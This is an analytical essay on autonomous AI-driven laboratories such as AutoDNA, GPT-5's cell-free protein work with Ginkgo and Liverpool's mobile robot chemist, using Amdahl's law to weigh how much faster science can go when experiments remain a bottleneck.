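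*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where several language model agents run experiments on DNA. The agents see each instrument as a set of commands with descriptions in plain English. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools small tubes, has one command that sets the temperature and another that starts the reaction. The coding agent wrote working code when it had these descriptions, but without them it produced only an outline with steps such as "mix" and "incubate", which no machine could run. With the descriptions, it also found that it had left out a step that moves liquid into the wells, so the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells.

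Scientists and engineers can take weeks to set up an experiment on a laboratory robot, according to *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments*, from PNNL, an American national laboratory. PNNL researchers built AutoLabs, an agent that translates a scientist's request into instructions for the robot. A language model then checks the instructions against a checklist of units, delays and transfers between plates. The robot fully carried out two of the five test experiments, according to R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop*.

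A check of this kind can reject a design that the machines can't run, but it may pass one that makes no scientific sense. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues found two badly flawed designs among 480 plates that GPT-5 had designed and machines had run. In one, a mistake in converting nanolitres to microlitres left only glucose and ribose in each well, even though the machines followed the instructions correctly.

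### From Adam to Liverpool's mobile robot

Closed-loop laboratories are older than language models. In 2009, researchers reported that a robot called Adam had proposed and tested hypotheses about the genes behind certain yeast enzymes. *Genesis* (2024), a paper by Adam's builders, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* reports that manual experiments later confirmed Adam's conclusions.

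*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and Gusev, 2020) describes a robot at the University of Liverpool that moved between ordinary laboratory instruments to search for a better photocatalyst, a substance that uses light to produce hydrogen from water. Over eight days it ran 688 experiments, varying ten quantities. It chose each batch by Bayesian optimisation, in which a program fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks new mixtures whose predicted activity is either high or very uncertain. The best mixture was six times as active as the one the robot started with.

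The robot in The Verge's *Robotic lab assistant is 1,000 times faster at conducting research* worked 154 hours a week, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. Working without breaks therefore can't be the main reason for the speed-up in the title, although the article says it is. ChemistryViews reports the researchers' other estimate, that a person might need months for a similar study. If that means six months, the robot was about 23 times as fast, not counting the roughly two years the team spent setting it up.

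Andy Cooper, who led the laboratory, told The Verge that he wouldn't have asked a student to do the search, because it could have taken an entire PhD. He said speed wasn't necessarily the point. Without the robot, nobody would have done the experiments, and a comparison of working hours doesn't measure that benefit.

### GPT-5 and the price of a protein

Cell-free protein synthesis makes a protein in a mixture of extract from broken-up bacteria, DNA that encodes it, and various chemicals. OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks had GPT-5 look for mixtures that would make a fluorescent protein more cheaply. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed 29,527 mixtures and Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston tested them.

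GPT-5's best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. It also made 27% more protein per litre. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

Smith and colleagues took the figures for the earlier recipe from the published paper, so part of the improvement could come from differences between the two laboratories. The earlier mixture cost $1,676 per litre and the new one about $1,283. Roughly $330 of the $393 difference came from using less bacterial extract and DNA, by far the most expensive ingredients. But Smith and colleagues list those smaller amounts as standard for all their reactions, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose them. GPT-5 contributed more to the savings on other chemicals and to the higher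 yield, although Ginkgo's staff also helped raise the yield by improving the extract and the DNA.

People also wrote the programs that ran the machines, prepared and loaded the materials, and bought chemicals that GPT-5 had suggested in its notes. When identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40%, they reformulated some of the ingredients.

Yield also depended on the container. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells the machines used for screening, probably because the wells let in less oxygen. Researchers tested another of the best mixtures on 12 other proteins, and only six came out in amounts large enough to see with a standard test. The discovery is therefore a cheaper way to make one protein, and the method may need further adjustment for others.

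### A failed prediction about yeast

Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden gave their system the more open task of finding out how nutrients change yeast's response to chemical stress. The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes how a program searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical rules. Combining these rules with measurements of the cells' chemistry produced 1,933 hypotheses. A language model helped design the experiments and translated them into machine instructions.

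The team tested hypotheses about five amino acids, and several failed. For example, the results didn't support the system's prediction that glutamate would protect yeast from formic acid by a particular mechanism. The researchers fed the new measurements back into the system, which ranked other substances that might explain resistance to the acid and picked out aminoadipate. In a further experiment, growth under formic acid stress improved by about 7% for each additional millimole of aminoadipate per litre. The researchers say nobody had shown this protective effect before.

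People defined the scope of the research, carried plates between machines and replaced supplies. The count of 1,933 hypotheses is a poor measure of how much the system discovered, since a program can generate hypotheses with almost no effort and the team tested only some of them. The aminoadipate result is better evidence, because a measurement ruled out one explanation and led to a new one that passed its own test.

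### Three laboratories from 2026

PoLARIS, a laboratory at North Carolina State University, makes nanoplatelets, crystals a few billionths of a metre thick that absorb and emit light. People choose the starting materials and the goal, in this case to make lead-free crystals glow as brightly as possible. Each recipe reacts inside its own tiny flowing droplet. An instrument measures the result, and the software adjusts the next recipe. PoLARIS ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, or one every six minutes, and made the crystals brighter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *حين يختار المختبر تجربته التالية… الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صميم الاكتشاف*.

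A robot in Warsaw looked for new reactions that yield mainly one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule, which matters for drugs because the two forms can have different effects in the body. It made more than 3,000 decisions in 30 days. The researchers analysed 100 selected reactions and found four that nobody had described before (Spider's Web, *Polski robot odkrył cztery nowe reakcje. Chemicy oddali mu stery w laboratorium*, 2026). The software had first learned how to search through 30 million training interactions in simulated experiments, which would have taken the real robot more than 800 years at its pace of about 100 decisions a day. The researchers still had to run real reactions to find out which molecules formed.

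AutoDNA's agents tried to improve a method that builds DNA one letter at a time. They changed the washing liquid, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients, and the yield per letter rose from 93.0% to 98.0% in four rounds. For a strand of 100 letters, that raises the share of complete strands from about one in 1,400 to about one in seven. When the agents then tried to save time, the yield fell slightly and they stopped. The final yield was comparable to the best that human experts had reported.

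The researchers published a later version of this work in *Nature* in November 2026. 中村 (2026) reports in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that AutoDNA wrote digital data into DNA and recovered it without errors, using 11,382 instrument operations. The automation was difficult, but the researchers already knew the message, so recovering it taught them about the equipment rather than about DNA. People still restocked the laboratory and maintained its machines.

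### Could a computer have produced these results?

A powerful enough computer might in principle calculate how a photocatalyst behaves from the laws that govern its atoms, but according to Chaotropy, the Liverpool paper says that atomistic simulations can't yet fully capture mixtures this complex. The same is surely true of a bacterial extract with thousands of components, and nobody could simulate one without first measuring what it contains. The catalyst's activity, the protein yields, the effect of aminoadipate on yeast and the four new reactions all depended on new measurements.

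But an agent can sometimes think of a good recipe without testing anything. Before GPT-5 saw Jewett's paper, it reasoned that the usual building blocks for RNA were too expensive and recommended several of the cheap ingredients that made his recipe successful. Some of this may have come from its training data, but the idea didn't depend on the new experiments. The experiments showed which of the suggested ingredients worked, and in what amounts.

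An automated laboratory can also misinterpret real measurements. In 2023, the A-Lab in Berkeley, whose robots experiment on real substances rather than in simulation, reported that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Scientific American reports that the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

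### How much does laboratory feedback help?

None of these studies compared the same agent with and without its laboratory results. The GPT-5 project comes closest, because the model designed its first round of 7,502 mixtures without any data. In the second round it had the results of the first, and it found cheaper mixtures that made about as much protein. But Smith and colleagues did not have GPT-5 design another batch without the data as a control, and such a batch might also have included cheaper mixtures.

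The biggest jump came in the fourth round, but by then too much had changed to identify the cause. GPT-5 had gained a computer, internet access, more detailed measurements and Jewett's paper. Ginkgo had also improved the extract and the DNA. Smith and colleagues attribute the jump to all these changes together.

Another laboratory used agents to improve an enzyme that copies DNA. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* reports that the success rate rose from about 60% in the first round to 65% and then 70%. The system may have been learning from its results, but later rounds also started from better enzymes.

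A fairer test would divide identical agents into three groups. One would receive its own results, another would receive results from unrelated mixtures as a placebo, and the third would receive none. All three would have the same number of experiments, and a laboratory would measure their final recipes. This would show how much an agent gains from the information in its measurements, as Bellam's placebo did for search tools. Testing 20 extra mixtures from each group would take little work compared with the tens of thousands in the GPT-5 project.

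Such a test would measure only how much feedback improves the agent's choices. Every group would still need a laboratory to find out which recipe was best.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets, the whole job speeds up by

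S = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose experiments take 30% of the time in a research project and reasoning takes the other 70%. If reasoning became ten times as fast, the project would go 2.7 times as fast. However fast reasoning became, the project could go at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast.

| Share of the project that is reasoning | Reasoning 10 times as fast | Reasoning 1,000 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
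|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

Once reasoning is ten times as fast, speeding it up further does little to speed up research unless reasoning was nearly all of the work. Waiting for processors can similarly limit the pace of research that runs entirely on computers.

A closed-loop laboratory may already be near this limit. *Exploring Benchmarks for Self-Driving Labs using Color Matching* (2023) describes a robot that mixed colours to match a target. In one run of 8 hours and 12 minutes, the robot spent 5 hours and 10 minutes mixing and 3 hours and 2 minutes moving samples. Those two tasks took up the whole run, so a better program could have shortened it only by using fewer mixtures. Moving samples instantly would have made the run about 1.6 times as fast.

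### Kurzweil and Amodei on the speed of science

Kurzweil suggested that artificial scientists might make a thousand years of progress in one year, a speed-up of 1,000. By Amdahl's law, a project that now takes a year could then include no more than about nine hours of experiments and other work that the machines couldn't speed up. Chaotropy reports that Kurzweil went on to imagine scientists who were a million times faster and made a century of progress in an hour. That would leave about 36 seconds for such work in a project that now takes a year.

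Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic sells language models, makes a much more modest prediction in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He thinks powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years, about a tenfold speed-up. He expects limits on this progress because cells and animals grow at their own pace, data may be missing, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and human habits slow trials and the adoption of new treatments.

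Chaotropy treats the pace of experiments as a fixed limit, while Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles over time. He argues that much progress in biology has come from a small number of discoveries, often new ways to measure or change living things, and that cleverer researchers could make such discoveries more often. A better microscope or gene-editing method speeds up many other experiments.

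Amdahl's law can't decide between them, because it assumes that the rest of the work stays the same. If better reasoning also makes the experimental part *e* times as fast, the formula becomes

S = 1 / ((1 − *p*)/*e* + *p*/*s*).

If experiments take 30% of a project's time and reasoning becomes instantaneous, the project can speed up by at most 3.3 × *e*, where *e* is the factor by which experimental time is cut. Cutting that time to a tenth raises the limit from 3.3 to 33. Kurzweil's thousandfold speed-up would require cutting it to about a three-hundredth. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much experimental time can be cut.

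OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes repeated rounds of experiments as the bottleneck in much of life science and says that autonomous laboratories are built to remove it. The GPT-5 project took six months. Each reaction took about 20 hours, so the six rounds needed at least five days of reaction time. The model's thinking can't plausibly account for the rest of the six months. Most of that time probably went on running and supplying the machines, preparing materials and changing the set-up. Better organisation could speed up all of these without making any reaction faster.

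### Fewer experiments

In 2021, a robotic laboratory and a remote program using Bayesian optimisation jointly optimised a test of an enzyme's activity. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* reports that the program succeeded after testing 7% of the possible combinations. An experienced biologist wouldn't have tested every combination either, so the saving in experiments compared with normal practice was probably less than 93%.

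A robot in Japan tested 143 of about 200 million possible sets of conditions for turning stem cells into retinal cells. *Bayesian Optimization in Bioprocess Engineering* reports that the best result scored 88% higher for pigmentation than the best earlier manual result. But the 200 million is not a good measure of how clever the search was. If *n* conditions are tested at random, the chance that at least one is among the best 1% is 1 − 0.99^*n*. With 143 conditions, that is about 76%, whether there are 200 million possibilities or 20,000. Comparing the search with random choices would show how much it added. The search also took 111 days, probably mainly because cells take a long time to grow.

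A poorly suited program can increase the number of experiments needed. *AutoSciLab* (2024) needed about 500 experiments to work out how a thrown object's maximum height depends on its initial speed, while trying evenly spaced values would have taken about ten.

Recorded data can make an experiment unnecessary. The Chalmers system proposed that proline protects yeast from formic acid, but its database already contained measurements that contradicted this hypothesis, because the researchers had used proline as a control in an earlier experiment. The system therefore gave a new experiment low priority.

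### Running experiments side by side

Running experiments at the same time shortens the wait for results without reducing the number of experiments. AutoDNA's agents combined similar procedures so that a pipette could fill several tubes in one movement. According to Wu and colleagues, this cut the time for one set of experiments from 1,435 minutes to 399, a 3.6-fold speed-up. The *Nature* version reports a 3.2-fold speed-up for concurrent procedures, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026).

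Running experiments in parallel works best when they don't depend on one another. With 100 machines, a laboratory can finish 1,000 independent one-day experiments in ten days. If each experiment depends on the result of the one before, the work takes 1,000 days no matter how many machines there are. Larger batches save time, but they give the agent fewer chances to learn from its results. Ten rounds of 100 experiments may therefore find a better recipe than a single round of 1,000, but they take ten times as long if the laboratory has enough machines to run all 1,000 at once.

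### Screening candidates by computer

Simulation and prediction can eliminate many candidates before anyone makes them. XtalPi, a Chinese company, generated millions of possible molecules for treating a form of stomach cancer and narrowed them to hundreds by computer. Robots then tested these on lab-grown tissue, according to Mint. Shi Xuekun, a manager at the company, thinks smarter models could eventually predict the results of experiments, and that he might then need fewer robots.

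The saving from screening depends on how well the program predicts experimental results. A method that discards good candidates will look efficient, because nobody tests what it rejects. A search for solar materials based on PBE band gaps, for example, would reject silicon. Researchers can check for such errors by making and testing a random sample of the rejected candidates, but this uses up some of the experiments that the screening saved.

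Faster reasoning can also leave more ideas waiting for laboratory tests. Asharq Al-Awsat describes a growing gap between how many recipes algorithms suggest and how many laboratories can test. It cites an essay in *Science* by Milad Abolhasani, one of the scientists behind PoLARIS, who proposes connecting laboratories so that each can learn from the others' results. He has an obvious professional interest in more automated laboratories, but the problem he describes is real, since extra suggestions are useful only if somebody can tell which are worth testing.

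### What do laboratory scientists say?

A 2026 survey of life science professionals by the Pistoia Alliance, an industry non-profit, found that only 1% reported value from AI at the laboratory bench. 54% said that teams working on regulatory submissions and reports were benefiting, and 13% saw value in automating workflows and experiments.

R&D World cites these figures in an article about Benchling, published the day the laboratory software company launched a product that links instruments to scientific records. Benchling's chief executive argues that AI for science "has a big wet lab problem". The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells software meant to address part of the problem. The survey could still be accurate, but it measures what respondents say about AI in their field at present, and few of them are likely to have used anything like AutoDNA. A low figure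 could mean that AI is little help with experiments or that few laboratories have connected it to their instruments.

Benchling's president, Ashu Singhal, divides laboratory work into rough thirds: tests that laboratories repeat often enough to justify automating in-house, tests they can send to outside companies, and one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automation. Because of that last third, he doesn't expect people ever to leave the laboratory completely. These are one executive's estimates, but they fit the cases so far. The Liverpool robot, PoLARIS and Ginkgo's machines each repeated one kind of experiment many times with different ingredients or amounts. A scientist with a new hypothesis may need an experiment that nobody has done before, and somebody may have to spend weeks setting it up.
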